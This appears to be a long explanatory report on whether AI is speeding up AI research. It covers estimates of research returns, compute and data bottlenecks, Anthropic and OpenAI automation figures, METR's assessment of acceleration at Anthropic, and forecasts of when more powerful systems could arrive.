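With r = 0.7, β is about 1.43. A doubling of *A* again doubles the effort, but progress becomes 2.69 times harder, so the next doubling takes 35 percent longer.

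| Doubling of AI software | Days needed if r = 3 | Days needed if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 19 | 41 |
| Third | 12 | 55 |
| Fourth | 7.6 | 74 |
| Fifth | 4.8 | 100 |
| Total | About 73 | 300 |

If r stayed at 3, the equation would give infinite progress after about 80 days, but r has to fall as software approaches the limit of what a fixed set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson doubt that this limit lies just above human level. By their rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, while developers used close to 10^26 to train the largest models of early 2025. If a brain can learn to do research with a hundredth of the computation, it should be possible to train AI much more efficiently, although estimates of what a brain computes are very uncertain.

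The case below 1, which Eth and Davidson call a "fizzle", is less reassuring than that name might suggest. Five doublings in 300 days is a 32-fold improvement. They put that in the same range as the yearly progress of frontier AI when they wrote, counting both software and hardware, but it would start from systems that could already replace human researchers. A government would face about a year of very fast change before the slowdown became obvious.

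### What are the estimates of r?

Researchers estimate r from historical data, from a period when people did the research. They divide the growth rate of AI software efficiency by the growth rate of cumulative research effort. If efficiency doubles twice while cumulative effort doubles once, r is 2.

Eth and Davidson took most of their figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. For image recognition, Epoch measured the fall in the computing power needed to train a system to a given accuracy and used the number of people publishing in the field as a proxy for effort. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson adjusted these figures upwards because the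 figures leave out most improvements made after a model's initial training and most new abilities. They thought each omission might double r. Their best guess for r was about 1 to 4.

The upward adjustments are judgement calls, and without them the evidence points to a value much closer to 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden built a more detailed model that also includes the initial jump from automation, the distance to the limits of software, and the waste from working in parallel. Tadepalli lists their central value of r as 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That agrees with Eth and Davidson's guess, but their paper acknowledges that both works draw heavily on the same earlier estimates, so the agreement adds little evidence. For language models, the most relevant kind of system, Tadepalli also lists an estimate by Anson Ho and Parker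 Whitfill of 1.89, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21.

Tadepalli's own estimate, from 27 October 2026, is the newest. He finds that the efficiency of AI models has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff at frontier laboratories about 2.4-fold. Dividing the two growth rates gives 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which are automated, so he estimated the capability return from METR's *time horizon*. This is the length of task that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon of frontier models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If the tasks in AI research vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that only humans could do before. After leaving out the part of the trend due to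 bigger training runs, he gets a capability return of 3.45, well above the 1 that his condition requires.

The 3.45 figure deserves little weight because it depends on the assumptions that length alone makes a task hard for AI and that 96 test tasks represent all of AI research. If some short tasks, such as deciding which of two ideas to drop, resist automation for years, limited AI capability could hold back progress after all.

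Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with the inputs varied across their plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49 percent of them. He stresses that this is not a probability of an intelligence explosion. The simulations are more useful for finding out which inputs matter. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

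### Would a shortage of computing power stop the loop?

All the historical estimates come from years in which laboratories kept getting more chips. Researchers use chips to test ideas as well as to train and run models, so some of the progress credited to people may be due to hardware. If AI multiplied the number of researchers but not the number of chips, millions of researchers might have to wait for the same chips.

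Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power. They collected wages, staff numbers, chip prices and computing use for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They used these to estimate the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily a company can use more of one input in place of another and is zero when it needs both in fixed proportions. If the elasticity is above 1, more labour can make up for scarce chips, and the ordinary condition for an explosion, r > 1, applies. If it is below 1, chips eventually hold back progress however much AI labour there is. An explosion would then require ideas to get *easier* to find as the field advances, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

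The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is 2.58 in one version of the model and −0.10 in another. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same data therefore suggest that labour replaces computing power very well or hardly at all, depending on the version.

The two versions disagree because they measure the computing input differently. The first counts raw computing power, whose price fell sharply compared with wages. Laboratories responded by switching toward it, devoting a larger share of their spending to computing. The second counts experiments near the size of a frontier model. Frontier models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation got cheaper. In this version, laboratories seem to have spent a larger share on computing because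 they couldn't do without it.

The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume, based on a single press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. They warn that if the ratio changed much over time, both estimates could be wrong. A later Epoch estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, is that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. The favourable result also depends on how chip prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1.

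In the middle case, where the elasticity is exactly 1, the loop depends on how much of research effort consists of thinking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 70 percent, roughly labour's share of American spending on research and development generally, which means r would have to exceed about 1.4. However, AI laboratories spend far more of their money on chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up only about a third of the cost of developing models. With a share of one third, r would have to exceed 3, and most of the central estimates above do not.

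Eth and Davidson give several reasons why a limited supply of chips might not prevent faster progress. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. AI systems doing the research could also find bugs in an experiment before running it, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and concentrate on methods that need little computing power, such as improving the tools around a finished model. They could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

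The reply that experiments will need less compute has a weakness. If algorithms become twice as efficient, developers can also train a frontier model that is effectively twice as large, and an experiment at the new frontier needs as many chips as before. Whitfill and Wu build this into their second version. They also show that learning from small experiments doesn't change the condition for an explosion if it reduces the compute needed by a constant factor. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. That seems possible, but the GPT-4 example shows only that people could make such predictions once, for some properties.

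Hans Gundlach and colleagues found, as Cunningham and colleagues report, that algorithms for initial training improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If the best ideas work only in big training runs, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips will gain less from using AI to do research. Cunningham and colleagues counter that researchers may have found ideas that suit large runs because they expected to have ever more chips. With a fixed supply, they would look for ideas that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do.

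The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. This economic loop is slower than the software loop because it requires building data centres. Shortages of power or money can also hold it back, as can local opposition, which helped to stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Slow experiments, data and judgement

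Some experiments take a long time however many researchers a laboratory has. Suppose a new model needs nine months of research and three months of training. Infinitely fast research would cut the total from twelve months to three, a fourfold speed-up. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms can shorten training as well, because a more efficient method reaches the same performance with fewer operations. Developers could also choose shorter runs, though they would give up some of the improvement that a longer run would bring, and some improvements need no new training run. Even so, adding researchers can't eliminate the delay entirely. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argued in a July 2026 report, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), that limits on doing research in parallel could delay a singularity even after AI has automated the work.

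Data could run short too. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues quote, argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". If so, part of the past progress credited to better algorithms came from better training data, and developers can probably make some of those gains, such as filtering out bad text, only once. The counterargument is that AI can help produce newer kinds of training data, such as practice problems with answers that a program can check. This argument is strongest for mathematics and coding, and weaker where checking an answer requires an expert or takes years.

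The hardest bottleneck to measure is judgement about what to try. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick only the low-hanging fruit. METR tested a similar idea using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, at roughly $2,500 for each one-percent gain, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. They had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. METR then let six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, try to improve an already highly optimised version. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found some cheap improvements but made little further progress after the first few thousand dollars.

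This is fairly strong evidence about what those agents could do by mid-2026. It is weaker evidence about their successors, because more capable agents could find improvements that these ones couldn't. Laboratories' own tests suggest that models are also getting better at choosing what to try next. AI can provide a one-off speed-up while people supply the judgement, but it needs good judgement of its own for the loop to run without them.

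AI may get past these obstacles in some areas but not in others. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part limits progress. For instance, if the code that runs a model uses half of a chip's potential, AI can at most double that code's speed. They also distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. AI could improve quickly at coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but slowly at managing a company. Even a narrow acceleration could be a serious concern for safety rules, because success at hacking is also often easy to check.

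### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues put the pieces together in a calculation of whether the loop already sustains itself. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort rises;
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
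- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

If the product is above 1, each round of improvement brings about a larger one.

For the first quantity, they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, which gives a return of 1. For the third, they use the historical relation between computing power and index scores, which implies that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With a return of 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research effort as the one before. The loop would therefore sustain itself only if a 4.5-point gain roughly doubled research productivity, which is an increase of about 15 percent per point.

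Cunningham and colleagues know least about the second quantity and could estimate it only roughly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. At 15 percent per point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was too weak to sustain itself over this period.

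They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from what staff believe about their own work. It also covers only human tasks, while research also depends on chips. Both reasons make the true number lower than 9 percent and strengthen the conclusion.

The 9 percent may understate the current benefit, because it is an average and Cunningham and colleagues believe that the benefit per point has been rising. Suppose the first eight points raised productivity by only 20 percent in total and the last eight supplied the rest of the fourfold gain. Each of the last eight would then have been worth about 16 percent, just above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year once every kind of improvement is included. Using that number and leaving the rest of the calculation unchanged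 would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, which the 9 percent average exceeds. On the other hand, OpenAI says that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing that much faster than the calculation assumes, the return on research is lower and the threshold is higher.

So the calculation is a reason to doubt that a self-sustaining acceleration had begun by mid-2026, but a poor basis for predicting that one won't begin in 2027. Two of the researchers who made it call the calibration "very loose" in the METR note and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

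Tadepalli's result is compatible with theirs because they ask whether recent AI has added enough research effort to sustain the loop, while he asks whether AI eventually would if capability and efficiency kept responding to research as they have in recent years. He also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, which makes an explosion look easier than it would be if computing power became scarce.

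Much of the remaining uncertainty is about facts that AI companies already know or could find out. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies, how research budgets are divided among people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. California's SB 53 does not require developers to publish any of these figures.

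## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is almost certainly speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best estimate so far, which is that the company's models now improve about twice as fast as they did before October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data, and METR thinks AI is responsible for most of the gain. But it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3, and Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the published version. OpenAI's data also suggest that AI is speeding up its research, but they don't include a figure for its overall pace.

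Some reported gains are much larger. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as they used to, some of its staff believe they are twelve times as productive, and one of its models made a piece of training code run 52 times faster. Each figure describes only part of the work, so none contradicts a twofold improvement overall.

### Code and agent activity

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code, its coding agent. The typical engineer, who now mostly directs and reviews, merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

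Lines of code are a poor measure of research progress because AI can produce extra lines with almost no effort. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in a 2025 post that engineers whose AI wrote 90 percent of their code would still be less than twice as productive, since they would use AI to produce a lot of code of very little value. Anthropic notes that GitHub, the platform that hosts most of the world's software, recorded about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025 and by mid-2026 was on course for about 14 billion in a year. The amount of useful software is unlikely to be growing that fast.

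If a project spends half its time on coding and AI makes the coding five times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.7 times as fast, so a company can have AI write 80 percent of its code without doubling its pace. The rest of the work can also slow down. Anthropic now produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and the company has added an automated Claude reviewer. In a retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website.

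OpenAI gave similar figures for its own staff in *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August its median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. An agent running around the clock counts as three workdays, so 3.1 is equivalent to roughly one such agent per researcher. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* says the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, "not how many researchers those agents can replace".

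OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. They had more computing power as well, so agents don't explain the whole increase. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions after attendance fell. Apparently researchers get stuck less often, or agents help them when they do. This is a small piece of evidence, but it is harder to inflate than the amount of code written.

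### Tests of what agents can do

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

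Anthropic warns against treating 52 as a real-world training speed-up, because the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. In METR's contest experiment, for example, agents that started from heavily optimised code soon ran out of improvements. A frontier developer's training code is presumably closer to METR's case, since the company has good reason to have optimised it already.

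Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents a more open-ended task than optimising a given program. The agents had to research whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is a problem in AI safety. A score of zero meant that the stronger model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 percent meant that it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97 percent, using $18,000 of computing and 800 hours of combined running time, about ten times what two people work in a week.

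But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the winning method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Developers need methods that do transfer, so the 97 percent overstates how much the agents contributed to making better models.

Anthropic has also tried to test Claude's research judgement. It found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then chose between Claude's suggestion and the researcher's. It chose Opus 4.5's suggestion 51 percent of the time and that of Mythos Preview, five months later, 64 percent of the time, a gain of about 17 moments.

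These were moments when the human had chosen badly. On a separate set of 127 moments when the human's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If researchers took a wrong turn at one decision in five, the two results together imply that Claude would beat them at about 29 percent of decisions. The improvement from one model to the next may well be real, but Claude did not yet make better decisions overall than the researchers it was helping.

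OpenAI's main claim, made on 6 September, is that it has reached its goal of an *automated research intern*, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It used an AI classifier to judge how well agents had handled researchers' actual requests between January and July. Success rates generally rose, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Agents must therefore have completed fewer than half of all tasks of that length without help.

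So the "intern" can do some tasks lasting days, yet often needs correcting on tasks lasting an afternoon. These facts are compatible if its reliability varies a great deal from task to task. The need for correction matters more for the pace of research, because someone has to notice when the agent has gone wrong.

### How much of the research does Claude lead?

In September Anthropic tried to put one number on all of this. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the two levels that matter most:

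- At AL3, AI "collaborates": it can do large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI "leads": it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of it was at AL5.

Anthropic calculated these shares from internal records, including Slack messages, using its own models as raters. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. If the raters overstated AI's share by the same amount every month, the trend would still be correct. But if newer models write more confident accounts of their own work, the ratings could rise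 even when AI isn't leading any more of the work.

The index also doesn't measure speed. Claude could lead a quarter of the work while the pace of development still depended on the other three quarters, and some of what it leads may be work that nobody would otherwise have done. In an earlier staff survey by Anthropic, 27 percent of Claude-assisted work was of that kind, such as making convenient dashboards. Some of this work is valuable, but leaving it undone would not have delayed the next model. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them.

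OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research task, again using categories from Epoch AI, and found growth in every category between January and August. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total, which suggests that this work remains with people. OpenAI says people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

### What the staff believe

Anthropic's employees have reported larger productivity gains each time the company asked. In the earlier survey, they estimated a 50 percent gain. In March 2026, the median of 130 research staff said they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would with no AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that by October, users of the most capable internal model were reporting about twelve times as much output, double what staff had reported for Claude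 Mythos 5 a few months before.

People are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown no longer applies. But the gap between the developers' estimates and their measured times is still a reason to distrust a figure of twelve.

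METR (2026) raised further problems in May, when it reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and the way Anthropic had framed them could have affected the answers. METR called the October polls, which were informal Slack votes, very weak evidence. The staff had answered with little effort, and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

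Even an accurate estimate of productivity gains would be hard to convert into a rate of AI progress. When its staff were reporting a fourfold gain, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Its author guesses that progress would double once people worked about five times faster, and says that the AI Futures Project's model implies about eight times.

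If staff really were twelve times as fast in October, progress had more than doubled by Redwood's conversion but was nowhere near doubling by Anthropic's. The polls therefore can't establish whether progress had doubled, and it is better to look at the models themselves.

### Are the models improving faster?

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and saw test scores for unreleased models, along with data on training, computing power and staffing. They wrote a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and did so heavily. METR was allowed to say that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on it.

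METR's central measurement compares how fast the score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered the interviews and the redacted data, and judged overall that models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes these findings at length.

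Anthropic had published lower figures shortly before, in the system cards that describe each new model's abilities and risks. METR's figure is higher than the one in the Claude Haiku 5.5 card because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimates also vary with the method of analysis.

| Estimate | How many times faster than before | Reported by |
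|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | At least 1.5 | Mowshowitz |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | Infobae |
| METR, including unreleased Anthropic models | 1.9 | Mowshowitz |
| METR, with other developers' models added | 1.4 | Lorica |
| METR, lowest and highest across methods | 1.1 to 2.9 | Lorica |

Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October. Mowshowitz says that without the unreleased models, one could argue that progress made a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise kept to its old rate. The unreleased models rule out that argument, but the public cannot test them, and METR itself did not have unrestricted access to them.

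There are ordinary reasons for doubt too. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on messier work. METR also thinks the rate before October 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make any later rate look fast by comparison. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the index, notes that most benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes scores at the top less certain.

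Still, the result surprised people who had been sceptical. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. An evaluator that changes its mind after seeing confidential data deserves more weight than one that finds what it predicted, but outsiders have to take its word for what the data showed.

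### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

Models can improve faster for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, nearly the same jump that METR found at Anthropic. That change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a new emphasis on reinforcement learning. People found this better method when AI was doing very little of the research.

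Anthropic at first gave a similar explanation for its own upturn. When Mythos Preview pushed the index above its old trend in the spring, the company credited advances by human researchers, according to the same summary.

METR reached a different conclusion about the autumn. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. It thinks other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. So Anthropic may have been right about the spring, and AI's share may have grown afterwards. The timing fits the automation index, which was below 1 percent in February, although two series that rise together could have a common cause.

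The 80 percent figure also changes what "twice as fast" means. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would still have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplied it by about 1.7. The research speed-up from AI could therefore still be below two in the month when METR reported a doubling. It could also be higher, because AI was already helping a little in the earlier period METR used for comparison.

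Anthropic told METR that research still advances mainly through people using AI, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress over the next twelve months. It is not confident in this conclusion because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

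All of this evidence concerns Anthropic. OpenAI has reported more activity and more capable agents, but it expects overall progress to rise more slowly than those measures, and no outsider has published a comparable study of its data. When METR included other developers' models in its calculation, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have sped up more than its competitors, or the estimate for Anthropic alone may be too high.

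### The dispute over a factor of two

The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic used a factor of two as its own test. The company's public risk report in August described the gain from AI as significant but less than twofold. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private report's numbers that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

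METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". That seems right, because the uncertainty was far larger than the estimate's distance from two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By November, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been passed.

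Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, so it benefits from looking fast, but it also benefits from staying below its own warning lines. Readers therefore can't tell whether to adjust its published figures up or down to correct for bias.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions by saying the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The second reason has some force. If the evidence shows which uses of AI speed up research most, publishing it could add to the acceleration that METR was asked to measure. But an official could read the full report without publishing it,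 and Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena it. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands against its safety policy.

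## How much sooner would more powerful systems arrive?

AI-accelerated research could bring more powerful AI systems months or several years sooner, depending mainly on whether the speed-up keeps growing. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027. The median expert in a spring 2026 survey put a broader milestone at 2050. Part of the gap between these dates comes from the different definitions.

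### From a speed-up to a date

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that some future system is eight years away at today's pace of research. If AI makes research 1.2 times as fast and the speed-up stays there, the system arrives in 8 ÷ 1.2, or about 6.7 years. If the speed-up starts at 1.2 but doubles every year, the progress made after *T* years is

1.2 × (2^T − 1) / ln 2,

which reaches eight years' worth after only about 2.5 years.

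| Speed-up at the start | What happens to it | Years until the system arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Stays constant | 6.7 |
| 2 | Stays constant | 4.0 |
| 1.2 | Doubles every two years | 3.5 |
| 1.2 | Doubles every year | 2.5 |
| 2 | Doubles every year | 1.9 |

How fast the speed-up grows matters far more than its present size. If it doubles every year, starting at 2 instead of 1.2 saves about seven months. A speed-up that starts at 1.2 and doubles every year saves more than four years compared with one that stays at 1.2. Most of the progress comes late. The first year brings 1.7 years' worth of progress, the second 3.5, and the last six months 2.8, so someone measuring the pace early on would see little unusual.

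NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. Its models are therefore about a year ahead of the old trend. If the company kept up this doubled pace, its models would gain another year on that trend every year. They would gain much more than that only if the pace kept rising.

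Assumptions about the speed-up can move a forecast by years. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates dramatically in 2027. In December, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, in significant part because the forecasters now assumed smaller research speed-ups before that point.

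### METR's time horizon

Several forecasts start from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, has the model attempt the tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model spends on them.

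In early 2025, METR found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates using more tasks, and the doubling time since 2024 came out at about three months. (The 131-day figure that Tadepalli used covers the period since 2023.)

METR warned in May 2026, on its results page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least that long. METR has too few longer tasks to find where a strong model starts to fail. Adding them is slow because METR has to time people on them, and a month-long task takes a person a month.

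Extrapolating the horizon is risky because small differences in its doubling time have large effects. Suppose the horizon was exactly 16 hours in March 2026. By mid-2028 it would reach about six weeks of full-time work if it doubled every seven months, ten months if it doubled every four months, and four years if it doubled every three months.

### The September paper on an intelligence explosion

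Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that "some tentative extrapolations" suggest AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. The 22 researchers are the most prominent group to publish such an extrapolation, and include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

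Chan and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every three months. If that trend continued, AI could complete projects lasting years, so their prediction of projects lasting only months allows for some slowdown. Their inference from test tasks to real research is weaker. They acknowledge that models with good benchmark scores don't always speed up real work, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete.

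They also calculate how quickly progress could accelerate once AI does all the research. They start from an estimate that better software alone doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. They average historical estimates from three fields of AI and find that each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, the pace would have risen tenfold, and developers would need only about five weeks to make the gains that now take them a year.

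The calculation leaves out shortages of chips and data and assumes that returns to research stay at their historical level. It also uses an average λ of 1.40, which is odd because duplicated work usually keeps λ below 1. With λ at 1 and the same ratio of λ to β, reaching the tenfold pace would take about 23 months. That is still very fast, so the conclusion depends much less on λ than on whether AI can do all the research and whether chips run short.

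Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the data settle little. In two of the three fields, the 90 percent range for r includes values below 1, the threshold for acceleration. They also accept that the growing supply of chips may have inflated the historical estimates, and that leaving out improvements made after initial training may have lowered them. They conclude that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it. This conclusion relies on the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, so it is not an independent finding.

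The time each cycle of the feedback loop takes also limits progress. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord treats this "generation time" as pivotal and argues that growth towards infinite progress in finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. For example, if every new generation needed a three-month training run, a developer could produce at most four in sequence each year, however good its automated researchers were. Progress could still be faster than exponential.

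### The AI Futures Project's moving dates

The AI Futures Project tries to put all of this into one model, and its dates have moved a good deal. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the project's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, meaning he thought it as likely as not to arrive by mid-2028. This milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

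The model originally used METR's time horizon to set how capable an Automated Coder must be. The problem, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, is that nobody knows what horizon would be long enough to replace every engineer, or whether any finite horizon would be. In August they therefore added other methods and came to prefer one based on how much AI speeds up coding. They subtract one from the speed-up to get the gain from AI, estimate how fast that gain doubles, and extend the trend until it reaches the level they expect of an Automated Coder. For example, if AI makes engineers three times as fast, the gain is 2. After one doubling the gain is 4, and the engineers work five times as fast. The new methods shortened the forecasts only slightly.

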